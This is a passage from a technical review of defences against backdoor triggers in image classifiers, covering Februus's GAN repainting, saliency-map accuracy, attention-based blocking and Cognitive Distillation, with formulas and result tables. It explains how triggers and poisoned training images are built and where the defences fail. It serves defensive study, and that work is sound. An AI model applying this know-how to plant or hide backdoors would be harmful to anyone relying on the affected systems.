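The repainting network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce pictures and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator gets better at finding flaws, the generator has to avoid them to score well.

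Februus has one generator and two discriminators, a design adapted from a 2017 method for completing photographs. The global discriminator scores the whole picture, so it can penalize a patch that does not belong, such as blue sky in the middle of a stop sign. The local discriminator scores only the repainted region, so it can penalize blur or a wrong texture that would hardly affect the global score.

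Training uses clean pictures. The program covers a region of each with grey, choosing the place, size and shape at random because the defender cannot know what a trigger will look like. The generator fills the region. The program then adjusts the discriminators to score real pictures higher and repainted ones lower. After several such rounds, it adjusts the generator using a new batch of pictures, then starts again.

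Each discriminator D learns by minimizing this loss:

L_D = E[D(x̃)] − E[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x is a real picture, x̃ is a repainted one, and E is an average over many pictures. The first two terms are low when repainted pictures get low scores and real ones get high scores. If real pictures score 2.0 on average and repainted ones −1.0, the two terms add up to −3.0.

The discriminator could double all its scores and reach −6.0 without learning anything. The last term prevents this by adding a penalty if the slope of the score differs from 1 at x̂, a picture that lies between a real and a repainted one. λ sets the size of the penalty.

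The generator G minimizes a different loss:

L = E‖M * (G(x, M) − x)‖ − γ (E[D_global(x̃)] + E[D_local(x̃)])

The mask M is 1 in the region that the program covered and 0 elsewhere. The first term, the reconstruction loss, compares the repainted pixels with the originals inside that region. The originals are available because the program started from a complete picture and added the grey itself. The second term lowers the loss when the discriminators give the result high scores, and γ sets the weight of those scores.

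The reconstruction loss alone would give blurry results. Suppose that, judging by its surroundings, a pixel is equally likely to belong to white lettering, with a brightness of 255, or to a dark background, with a brightness of 55. A generator that always paints 255 is off by 200 half the time, so its average squared error is 20,000. One that always paints 155 is off by 100 every time, so its average squared error is only 10,000, even though that shade never occurs at that spot. The discriminators would soon learn to recognize such a shade, so the generator has to paint either lettering or background.

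Training the GAN requires no class labels, because the covered pixels serve as the target. Doan and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since unlabelled pictures are easy to collect. However, they trained the GAN on each task's full training set with the labels removed, which meant 4,591 pictures for Belgian signs and between 35,000 and 50,000 for each of the other tasks. SentiNet used 100 clean pictures per experiment. The GAN's training pictures must also be free of triggers, or the generator might learn that stickers are a normal part of signs.

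A generator trained only on clean pictures is unlikely to paint a sticker back into the hole if the grey covers the whole sticker. If a yellow rim of the sticker remains, the generator may extend the yellow inward, because it fills a region to match its surroundings.

### Results on four tasks

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB), 62 classes of Belgian traffic signs (BTSR) and photographs of 170 people from the VGGFace2 face dataset. They trained each backdoored classifier on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger, although 1% was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

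The CIFAR-10 trigger was an 8 × 8 pixel flower on a 32 × 32 pixel picture, or about 6% of its area, and the target class was "horse". The trigger for the German signs was a Post-it note, and for the Belgian signs it was a 32 × 32 pixel flower on a 224 × 224 pixel picture. Both had a speed limit as the target. For faces, the researchers used flag badges on shirts and a facial tattoo. People could use all of these triggers in the real world, but the researchers added them to the pictures digitally.

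| Task | Attack success rate, before and after | Restored accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% | 90.18% |
| GTSRB | 100% → 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% | 95.13% |
| BTSR | 100% → 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% | 95.60% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% → 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% | 91.79% |

The attack almost disappears in all four cases. An attack success rate of 0.12% on the Belgian test set amounts to about three signs out of 2,534. The classifiers also label repaired pictures about as accurately as networks without a backdoor label clean ones, so Februus does not merely replace the attacker's chosen error with another. The largest difference in accuracy on any task is 0.35 percentage points, in Februus's favour.

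Februus reduced accuracy on clean traffic signs by 1.65 percentage points for the German set and 1.44 for the Belgian set, which contradicts the abstract's claim of "no loss of performance" for both triggered and clean inputs. Because accuracy without the defence was 97%, these losses increased the number of errors by about half. The network misread about 208 more of the 12,630 pictures in the German test set with Februus than without a defence. On faces, the loss was only 0.07 points, or about nine pictures.

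The defender sets the threshold to keep accuracy losses under 2 points, so the small losses are not an independent finding either. Doan and colleagues list only a training set and a test set for each task, so they may have chosen the threshold using the same test images they used to measure accuracy.

On both kinds of traffic sign, triggered pictures fared better after the repair than clean ones. This is probably because the sticker draws the heat away from the sign, so Februus removes the sticker and leaves most of the sign as it was. On a clean sign, the hottest region is part of the sign itself, and its content may be impossible to infer from the rest. The digits on a speed-limit sign are an extreme case, because the red ring around them looks the same for 50 and 80. A GAN filling in the middle can paint convincing digits that show the wrong number. On a face, the features that remain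 visible also help to identify the person. This would explain why clean faces lost so little, although the researchers did not test it.

The clean figures matter more in practice than the triggered ones because nearly every picture that a car or a door camera takes is clean. On the German signs, the triggers would have to appear in about 1.7% of all pictures before Februus prevented more errors than it caused:

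1.65 / (1.65 + 96.64) ≈ 0.017

For faces, the break-even point is below 0.1%. But counting errors alone undervalues the defence, because an attacker can choose when and where the network fails. Misclassifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for example, is worse than most random mistakes.

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) later tested Februus and found much larger losses on clean pictures. However, they had to replace the GAN with a simple inpainting algorithm because the code that Doan and colleagues released does not include the program for training the GAN.

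### Several triggers and split triggers

Doan and colleagues also tried more complicated backdoors on the face-recognition task. In one network, a Vietnamese flag badge and a British flag badge both made the network predict the same target person. In another, different triggers made it predict different people. A third network had a trigger made of separate pieces.

| Backdoor | Attack success rate, before and after | Restored accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures without Februus | Clean accuracy with Februus |
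|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers, one target | 100% → 0.01% | 91.28% | 91.87% | 90.56% |
| Several triggers, a target for each | 100% → 0.04% | 91.80% | 91.87% | 91.02% |
| Trigger in several pieces | 100% → 0.32% | 91.42% | 91.81% | 91.36% |
| Trigger active only for chosen people | 97.95% → 15.24% | 83.61% | 90.72% | 89.60% |

Backdoors with several triggers are hard to detect by inspecting the network before use. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for a single class that an unusually small trigger can make the network predict, and earlier work had shown that triggers with different targets could evade it. Februus processes one image at a time, so if the person in the image wears a British badge, it only has to remove that badge, even if a Vietnamese badge would also have triggered the backdoor.

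A trigger in several pieces is harder to remove because Februus has to repair several regions of the same picture. It isn't limited to one region, since a thresholded heatmap can contain separate regions and the GAN was trained to fill holes in arbitrary places. After the repair, the attack success rate for these triggers was 0.32%. The example the researchers show has only two pieces, however, and the result may not extend to triggers that have many scattered parts or cover a large share of the picture.

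The Februus paper also reports that Grad-CAM still found the trigger when it appeared in new positions after training, but it supports this only with example pictures and gives no success rates. None of these attackers tried to distort the heatmap.

### Triggers that work only for chosen people

The last row of the table covers a backdoor whose trigger works only on pictures from chosen source classes, the kind that defeated SentiNet in Tang and colleagues' tests. Doan and colleagues picked 50 of the 170 people at random and trained the network to misidentify only those people as the target person when the trigger was present. The trigger worked on 97.95% of pictures of those 50 people, but also on up to 17.7% of pictures of other people.

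SentiNet would miss a badge that works only on one dishonest employee, because pasting it onto pictures of other people has almost no effect. Februus uses only the employee's own picture, where the badge does decide the label and so shows up in the heatmap. Once Februus removes the badge, the network classifies the employee's picture without a trigger.

In the experiment, Februus lowered the attack success rate to 15.24%, a large improvement. But about one attempt in seven still succeeded, and an attacker at a door can usually try again. Accuracy on the repaired images was 83.61%, about 7 points below the network's accuracy on clean faces. The researchers write that Februus did this without sacrificing accuracy. That is roughly true for clean images, where accuracy fell by 1.12 points, but not for repaired ones.

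The two figures for triggered pictures are also hard to reconcile. If 83.61% got the right label and 15.24% got the attacker's, only about 1% got any other wrong label, yet this network mislabels more than 9% of clean faces. The researchers may have measured restored accuracy on more people than the 50 for whom the trigger was meant to work. If so, restored accuracy for those 50 would probably be lower.

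Doan and colleagues do not explain why this backdoor was harder to remove. One possible reason is that the network has to recognize both the badge and the person before it gives the attacker's label. The face is then part of the evidence for that label, so some of the heat may move from the badge to the face. With the threshold unchanged, Februus would remove a piece of the face and leave some of the badge. The researchers say they could have lowered the attack success rate further by accepting lower accuracy. This fits the explanation, since a larger box would cover more of both the badge and the face.

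The experiment is also an easier case than the one Tang and colleagues used against SentiNet. Suppose SentiNet pasted the trigger onto 100 faces spread evenly over the 170 people. About 29 would belong to the chosen group, and the model would classify nearly all of those as the target, along with up to 12 or 13 of the other 71. A total of around 40 changed classifications might be enough for SentiNet to flag the picture. Tang and colleagues' trigger would change only about seven. Repair should have a clearer advantage against such a narrow trigger, but the Februus experiments did not include one.

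### Running time

Februus took an average of 29.86 milliseconds per picture on the face task, which used the largest network, and between 6 and 8 milliseconds on the other three tasks. Doan and colleagues measured these times on an ordinary desktop graphics card and compared them with a limit of about 100 milliseconds for self-driving cars. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 40 centimetres in 30 milliseconds.

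They also state that Februus is about 800 times as fast as SentiNet, which they say takes 23.3 seconds for the same task. Chou and colleagues reported that figure in the first version of their paper, in December 2018, as the total time when all steps run one after another. The same version gave 7.6 seconds with steps running in parallel. The final version gave 2.5 seconds, which makes Februus about 84 times as fast, though Februus ran on a newer graphics card.

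Much of the real difference comes from the design of Februus, which has no pasted pictures to classify and needs only one heatmap, one pass through the generator and one more classification. The repainting method also affects speed. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repainted regions with a diffusion model in 2026, a single reconstruction took 5.87 seconds on a much newer card.

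## How accurately saliency maps find the trigger

Februus can only remove a trigger that its heatmap highlights. Researchers can measure how often a heatmap highlights the trigger, because in a backdoored network they know what changed the prediction. Such knowledge is rare in research on saliency maps, since nobody knows which pixels a network relied on in an ordinary photograph of a boat, for example.

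The usual tests work around this gap. One compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which presents a newer relative of Grad-CAM, points out that this test penalizes a correct heatmap if the network relies on the background. For example, if a network recognizes boats by the water around them, its heatmap should highlight the water. Another test deletes the highlighted pixels and checks whether the prediction changes. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that the prediction can also change because pictures with deleted pixels differ from the training pictures. Retraining the network on such pictures solves that problem, but the test then examines a different network.

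Researchers can test saliency methods on artificial data for which the relevant inputs are known. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used data whose labels follow logical rules, and none of the saliency methods they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario. A backdoor allows a similar test on real photographs. The researcher adds the trigger to a photograph that the network classifies correctly. If the network's prediction changes to the target class, the trigger caused the change, so a heatmap for that class should highlight the trigger.

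However, the trigger may not be the only evidence for the new label. In the Februus experiment with a badge that worked only for chosen people, the network probably used the face as well. Yang and colleagues similarly object that an earlier benchmark of this kind does not guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the changed prediction. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes finding planted backdoors as a basic sanity check for tools that explain networks. A trigger that dominates the prediction should be easier to find than most ordinary evidence, so failure on this test is stronger evidence against a tool than success is in its favor.

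### Measuring the overlap

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the highlighted region with the true trigger region:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

The IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions do not overlap. The 32 × 32 pixel sticker on the stop sign covers 1,024 pixels. If the highlighted region is a 64 × 64 box that contains the whole sticker, the IoU is 1,024 / 4,096 = 0.25. If it is a 16 × 16 box inside the sticker, the IoU is 256 / 1,024, which is also 0.25.

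A defence that cuts out the large box removes the whole trigger, along with 3,072 pixels of the sign. If it cuts out the small box instead, three quarters of the sticker stays in place and the backdoor may still work.

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) uses two further scores that separate such cases. Both are computed after replacing the pixels in the highlighted box with those of the original photograph. The recovering rate is the share of pictures that the model then labels correctly. The recovering difference is the share of pixels that still differ from the original. In the example, this share is zero for the large box and 768 / 50,176, or about 1.5%, for the small one.

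The recovering rate measures how well a repair would work if the inpainting were perfect. It doesn't penalize oversized boxes, since a box around the whole image would restore everything. A high recovering rate with a low IoU therefore suggests a box that covers the trigger and much of the image around it.

### Seven saliency methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in 36 VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet networks that classify ImageNet photographs. Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. The other half had eight target classes each, with small triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The triggers appeared either in the bottom right corner or at random positions.

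The researchers sampled 100 test photographs and computed heatmaps for those on which the trigger worked. They used an edge detector to outline the hot areas in each heatmap, then drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the outlines. The table gives their published scores, averaged over the 36 networks.

| Method | How it scores the picture | Mean IoU | Mean recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
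| Backpropagation | Gradient of the prediction for each pixel | 0.44 | 76% |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, passing back only positive signals | 0.49 | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted feature maps | 0.30 | 64% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | 0.52 | 70% |
| Occlusion | Slides a cover over the picture and records changes in the prediction | 0.44 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | Alters groups of pixels and records changes in the prediction | 0.42 | 77% |
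| LIME | Hides varying parts of the picture and fits a linear model to the predictions | 0.39 | 89% |

Grad-CAM, which both SentiNet and Februus use, has the lowest mean on both scores, but its results depend heavily on the network. Its mean IoU was almost the same on VGG-16 (0.32) and ResNet-50 (0.33), but its recovering rate was 56% on VGG-16 and 89% on ResNet-50. On AlexNet, its mean IoU was 0.25 and its recovering rate was 46%. Lin and colleagues explain that the highlighted region covered the entire trigger on ResNet-50, but was often a small spot inside the trigger on VGG-16 and AlexNet.

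They conclude that only LIME uncovers the whole trigger region. The recovering rates support this better than the IoU scores do. For triggers of different shapes, LIME's recovering rate was between 75% and 100%, but its IoU was only 0.13 to 0.18. Its boxes were probably much larger than the triggers. This does no harm when the original pixels are available, but it would be a serious problem for a defence that has to repaint them.

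Larger triggers were harder to remove. With a trigger in the corner of the picture, LIME's recovering rate on VGG-16 fell from 98% for the 20-pixel square to 75% for the 40-pixel square and 60% for the 60-pixel square. Plain backpropagation on the same network highlighted only the edges of large triggers. In an AlexNet example, the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few pixels left over still caused the wrong label. Lin and colleagues warn that this makes it difficult for methods such as SentiNet and Februus to clean pictures with saliency maps.

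Occlusion and feature ablation divide the image in fixed steps, so they did worse when the trigger's position was random. For the 60-pixel square trigger on VGG-16, occlusion's recovering rate was 45% when the trigger was in the corner and 9% when it was at random positions. These two methods and LIME need only black-box access, but they are slow. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

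The scores do not translate directly into results for Februus, because a single stray hot spot far from the trigger enlarges the rectangle, while Februus would cut out only the spot itself. Some scores also rest on very few pictures. For triggers of different shapes at random positions, every recovering rate is a multiple of a quarter on VGG-16 and of a seventh on ResNet-50, which suggests that the trigger worked on only about four pictures for VGG-16 and about seven for ResNet-50.

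Lin and colleagues also compared the seven methods only with one another. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that saliency tools often struggled to beat trivial baselines in earlier tests. An edge detector applied to the photograph would be a useful baseline, since it can outline a grey square without using the network.

### Attention maps in vision transformers

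Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Each layer computes attention weights, which determine how much information each patch receives from every other patch. GradRollout, a saliency method for these networks, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the predicted class and combines the results across layers to score each patch.

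Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared GradRollout on three networks that use attention with Grad-CAM on three convolutional ones. They chose an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training pictures. The attacker starts with a picture t from the target class and a picture s̃ from another class, the source class, with the trigger pasted on it. The attacker then looks for a picture z that solves

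minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖² while keeping ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

Here f(z) is the network's internal representation of z, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. If the target class is "iPod" and the source class is "mountain bike", z looks like an iPod and has the correct label, but its internal representation is close to that of a mountain bike with the trigger. Training on such pictures makes the network associate the trigger with iPods.

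The researchers added 600 of these pictures to the ImageNet training set, about 0.05% of its size, and retrained only the final layer of each network. The trigger was a 30 × 30 pixel square. They repeated the experiment with ten pairs of source and target classes.

The defence in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) finds the hottest area of the heatmap, covers it with a black square the size of the trigger, and classifies the picture again. It does no inpainting. The table combines the overlap between the black square and the trigger with the results from the published version of the study. The last three networks in the table use attention.

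| Network | Mean IoU | Attack success rate, before and after | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 55.0% → 49.0% | 71.59% → 58.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% → 42.6% | 66.67% → 55.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.94% → 63.53% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.04% → 76.94% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.26% → 76.00% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6% → 31.0% | 81.72% → 74.20% |

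The defence stopped most of the successful attacks on the networks with attention, but hardly any on the convolutional ones. In the convolutional networks, the square usually missed the trigger and often hid the real object, so accuracy on clean pictures fell by 10 to 13 percentage points. The defence sometimes made attacks more successful. On ResNet-50, the attack that made the network label mountain bikes as iPods succeeded on 42% of pictures without the defence and 62% with it, probably because the square hid part of the bike.

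Even with attention maps, the defence is far from complete. On ViT-Base, restored accuracy rose from 21.4% to 66.0%, compared with an accuracy of 77.4% on clean pictures of the same classes. CaiT had the best overlap but also the highest remaining attack success rate. An average IoU of 0.66 could mean that the square usually left about a fifth of the trigger visible, or that it missed the trigger completely in some pictures. (CaiT's figures without the defence differ slightly between the two versions of the study, while those with the defence are identical.)

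Subramanya and colleagues attribute the gap to network design rather than the saliency method. They tried two other methods on ResNet-18, Score-CAM and FullGrad, and the attack success rate stayed between 42% and 43%. But they did not run Grad-CAM on the transformers, so the comparison changes both the network and the method.

It also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 usually covered the trigger. The attack is a likely reason for the difference. Lin and colleagues trained their networks on images containing the trigger, and Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps have worked on convolutional networks in such cases. In their own experiment, Subramanya and colleagues retrained only the final layer, so the convolutional layers could not develop feature maps for the trigger. The network had to recognize the trigger through features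 it had learned for other purposes, so Grad-CAM may not have produced a distinct hot spot.

The blocking defence assumes the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. When the researchers varied the black square from 10 × 10 to 70 × 70 pixels, the attack success rate was lowest at 30 × 30, the trigger's size, but every size was better than no defence. The defence also doubles the running time, because the network classifies each picture twice.

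A defender who controls training can make the network less sensitive to blocking. In one version, Subramanya and colleagues removed the patches with the highest saliency from the training pictures so that ViT-Base would learn to use more of each picture. This alone reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 42.0%, and blocking at inference brought it down to 8.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on clean pictures from the source classes was 82.67%, compared with 77.4% for the original network without it.

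The WaNet attack slightly warps the whole picture, so the defence has no small region to cover. Blocking the hottest area of the attention map reduced the attack success rate from 41.8% to 36.0%. Blocking a random area reduced it to 39.6%, so the attention map contributed only 3.6 points.

### Februus with other networks and heatmaps

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, compared Februus with their own defence, BDMAE, which repaints regions without reading the network's weights. They ran Februus with the repainting networks that Doan and colleagues had released. They had trouble using Grad-CAM on deeper networks, so they replaced it with two later variants, XGradCAM and Grad-CAM++, which weight the feature maps differently.

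In tests by Sun and colleagues on German traffic signs, restored accuracy was 50.9% and the attack success rate was 38.0% with XGradCAM, compared with 73.9% and 14.6% with Grad-CAM++. Both runs used the same triggers, classifiers and repainting network, so the 23-point gap in restored accuracy comes from the heatmap and the threshold chosen for it. Doan and colleagues had reported a restored accuracy of 96.64% and an attack success rate of 0.00% with the original Grad-CAM.

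Their test differed from the original in using a ResNet-18 classifier and much smaller triggers, from a single pixel to a 3 × 3 square on a 32 × 32 picture. The 3 × 3 square covers less than 1% of the picture, while the flower that Doan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 covered about 6%. The next table shows the results for a white 2 × 2 trigger on traffic signs at three thresholds.

| Heatmap | Threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Restored accuracy |
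|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98.5% | 95.5% | 4.4% |
| XGradCAM | 0.6 | 56.9% | 52.7% | 40.3% |
| XGradCAM | 0.7 | 74.4% | 81.2% | 17.6% |
| XGradCAM | 0.8 | 88.0% | 97.0% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.6 | 45.0% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.7 | 65.5% | 18.4% | 79.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.8 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 22.4% |

With Grad-CAM++, a threshold of 0.6 stops nearly all attacks, but the model mislabels more than half of the clean signs. At 0.8, it labels most clean signs correctly, but so many triggers remain that the defence is of little use. Doan and colleagues' rule allows accuracy on clean pictures to fall by less than 2 percentage points, and none of these settings meets it. To meet it, a defender would have to raise the threshold above 0.8, where even more triggers would probably remain.

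For each attack, Sun and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best combined accuracy on clean and triggered pictures. A real defender has no triggered pictures and could not do this. Sun and colleagues also picked the best layer for each network. Their results for Februus may therefore be better than a defender would get from the same heatmaps, even though the researchers were promoting another method.

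The defence failed differently on photographs of faces, by lowering accuracy on clean images. On VGGFace2 with a ResNet-50 classifier, clean accuracy fell from 95.5% without a defence to 65.5% with XGradCAM and 63.1% with Grad-CAM++. Doan and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.07 points on faces. Restored accuracy on triggered faces was much higher, about 89% with both heatmaps, probably because the trigger drew the heatmap away from the face, as it seems to have done with the traffic signs in the original tests.

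The average attack success rate on these faces was just under 6%, but one of the five triggers still worked on about 29% of pictures, while the others hardly ever worked. An average over several triggers can therefore be low even when one of them works often enough for an attacker to use.

Changing only the classifier also changed the results. On CIFAR-10, restored accuracy with XGradCAM was 90.0% for a small convolutional network like the one Doan and colleagues used, 83.9% for ResNet-18 and 45.7% for VGG-16. With Grad-CAM++, the figures were 91.2%, 88.4% and 77.5%, in the same order. On faces, VGG-16 with XGradCAM lost about 10 points of clean accuracy, compared with 30 for ResNet-50, but 17.7% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 5.8% for ResNet-50. Februus's results on one network may therefore not hold for another, even on the same pictures.

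### Choosing the layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, although most defences use the last. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the last layer with a middle one in a DenseNet-121 network built to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. The network's backdoor trigger was a black square of one to 16 pixels. Even the single-pixel trigger had an attack success rate of up to 100%.

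In the researchers' example, the last layer's heatmap moved towards the breastbone when they added the trigger there, but the middle layer's heatmap located the trigger more precisely. They suggest that this is because a few black pixels are a simple pattern, which earlier layers detect better than later ones. Middle layers often have a finer grid, but the researchers chose one whose feature maps had the same dimensions as the last layer's. The difference between the two heatmaps was clearer after one and four rounds of training than after twelve.

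The evidence is thin because Nwadike and colleagues show heatmaps for only one X-ray and give no overlap scores. The trigger was also in the centre of the picture, where a heatmap could highlight it by chance. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for a bias towards the centre, and that a few example maps cannot show whether a heatmap is informative or merely favours certain positions. Nwadike and colleagues also did not test a trigger placed where a doctor would expect signs of the disease. Even a precise heatmap of such a trigger would look normal.

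## Searching for the smallest part of an image that fixes the prediction

A defender who relies on a Grad-CAM heatmap has to choose a threshold, and in Sun and colleagues' tests a small change in that threshold determined whether Februus stopped an attack. A defender can instead search for a mask that keeps as little of the image as possible without changing the network's output. The search tests each mask by running the network on what is left of the image, and it can keep or drop single pixels.

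*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a detector called Cognitive Distillation. A network needs much of an ordinary stop sign to label it, but if the sign has a trigger sticker on it, the sticker alone is enough to fix the prediction. An unusually small mask is therefore a reason to suspect a trigger.

### The objective of Cognitive Distillation

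For each picture x, Cognitive Distillation looks for the mask m that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(x')‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β TV(m)

where x' = m * x + (1 − m) * δ

Here f is the network's output, and x' is the image with everything outside the mask filled with the colour δ. The mask has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values.

The output difference, ‖f(x) − f(x')‖₁, is small if the network responds similarly to the masked and whole images. The defender can compare either the class scores before they are converted to probabilities or the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Neither comparison requires knowing the true class or guessing the target class.

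The mask total, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of all the mask values, so minimizing it favors masks that keep little of the image. Without this term, the best solution would be to keep the whole image, because the output difference would then be zero. The weight α sets how much output difference is acceptable in return for a smaller mask.

The smoothness term TV(m), or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values. If a mask keeps 16 pixels, there are 16 places where a kept pixel borders a removed one when the kept pixels form a 4 × 4 block, and 64 when they are scattered. The term therefore favours connected shapes, which are easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that its weight β hardly affected detection.

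The filler δ is a single random colour for the whole removed area, redrawn at every step. Huang and colleagues first tried black. With a black filler, removing a dark pixel changes almost nothing, so the search drops dark pixels even if the prediction depends on them. On a trigger made of black and white squares, the mask kept only the white ones. A changing colour solves this problem because a black square stays black only if the mask keeps it.

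The search works like training, but adjusts the mask instead of the network's weights. At each step the program draws a filler colour, builds x', runs the network on it and computes the objective. It then works backwards through the network to find how the objective would change with each mask value, and adjusts all the values slightly. The defender needs white-box access to the network to compute these gradients. Huang and colleagues used 100 steps per picture.

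### From mask totals to a decision

The following invented numbers show the objective for three masks on a 32 × 32 pixel stop sign, first clean and then with a 4 × 4 pixel trigger sticker. The objective omits the smoothness term and uses a weight α of 0.01, the value Huang and colleagues used for class scores on small pictures.

| Part kept | Mask total | Clean sign: output difference | Clean sign: objective | Triggered sign: output difference | Triggered sign: objective |
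|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1,024 | 0 | 10.24 | 0 | 10.24 |
| Most of the sign, without the sticker's place | 300 | 0.5 | 3.50 | 12.0 | 15.00 |
| Only the sticker's place | 16 | 9.0 | 9.16 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

The best of these masks for the clean sign keeps most of the sign and has a total of 300, while the best for the triggered sign keeps only the sticker and has a total of 16.

To decide which totals are suspicious, the defender computes masks for a set of pictures known to be clean and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The detector flags a new picture if its mask total is at or below

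t = μ − γσ

where γ sets the sensitivity. Suppose the clean totals have a mean of 290 and a standard deviation of 60. With γ = 1 the threshold is 230, so the triggered sign is far below it and the clean one passes.

Huang and colleagues set γ to 1 when they needed a fixed threshold. If clean totals follow a normal distribution, this flags about 16% of clean pictures, which is too many for a camera whose pictures are almost all clean. With γ = 2, the share falls to about 2.3%, and the threshold in the example drops to 170, still far above the triggered total of 16. Lowering the threshold misses few attacks when triggered totals are that small, but it misses more when they are closer to the clean totals.

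### Detection scores

Huang and colleagues tested twelve attacks, each with 5% of the training images poisoned. They ran eleven on CIFAR-10, only BadNets on German traffic signs, and two on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image has a smaller mask total than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% for a detector that guesses.

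They measured it separately on training and test pictures. Someone who trains a network on data from a doubtful source can compute a mask for every training picture and remove the suspicious ones. Someone who has received a finished network can only check pictures as they arrive, so the test scores are the relevant ones.

| Method | What it looks for | AUROC, training pictures | AUROC, test pictures |
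|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation, class scores | Small mask total | 96.45% | 94.90% |
| Cognitive Distillation, feature maps | Small mask total | 92.66% | 91.74% |
| Frequency | Unusual frequencies in the picture | 84.62% | 82.51% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Low loss early in training | 83.61% | – |
| Activation clustering | Separate groups in the network's features | 82.60% | 73.21% |
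| STRIP | Predictions that survive blending | 78.61% | 75.96% |
| Spectral signatures | Outliers in the network's features | 63.83% | 49.58% |

The frequency detector ran only on CIFAR-10. On the same eleven attacks, the class-score version of Cognitive Distillation averages 93.6% on test pictures, so its lead over that detector is 11 points instead of 12.

Cognitive Distillation's lowest test score, 85.31%, was for an attack that combines a patch with noise and leaves the poisoned pictures correctly labeled. STRIP scored 96.04% on that attack, and it also scored higher on the plain BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, with 97.66% to Cognitive Distillation's 94.72%. But STRIP scored only 48% to 59% on triggers that restyle the whole picture, such as a photo filter, while Cognitive Distillation scored 89% to 97%.

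Cognitive Distillation detected Li and colleagues' faint-noise trigger, which differs from picture to picture, with an AUROC of 99.99% on ImageNet test pictures. The method compares only the size of each picture's mask, so the trigger's pattern doesn't have to be the same in every picture.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that input-dependent triggers can get past inference-time defences. Huang and colleagues got 97.85% when they tested one such attack, but they used only its trigger patterns, not its changes to the training procedure. An attacker who supplies a finished network can make those changes.

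As with Februus, the results vary with the network. For the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on training images was 100.00% with ResNet-18 but 74.10% with a related 101-layer network. STRIP scored 98.65% on the 101-layer network. A defender who knew only the average would greatly overestimate the protection for that network.

AUROC is also a poor guide to how many alarms are false when triggers are rare. The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure. It averages the share of flagged pictures that have a trigger as the detector flags more pictures. If 5% of pictures have triggers, ranking them at random would score about 5%. On training pictures, the class-score version of Cognitive Distillation averaged 76.78%, compared with 51.96% for activation clustering, the best of the other methods. With the 101-layer network and the BadNets trigger, the class-score version scored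 only 12.78%.

### Clean images that depend on a small detail

A small mask total means that a small part of the image was enough to fix the prediction. A trigger is one possible reason, but some classes depend on a small detail even without one. A speed-limit sign for 30 differs from one for 80 by a single digit, and a photograph of a person belongs to the class "glasses" because of a few pixels around the eyes.

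The traffic-sign results suggest that some clean images also have very small masks. With ResNet-18, the AUROC on training pictures was 97.35%, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 44.90%. Both figures would fit if about 2.65% of the clean signs had smaller mask totals than every triggered sign. Any threshold that caught a triggered sign would then also flag all of those clean signs. The network might recognize these signs by a detail, or respond to them much as it does to a blank picture, so that almost nothing has to stay in the mask.

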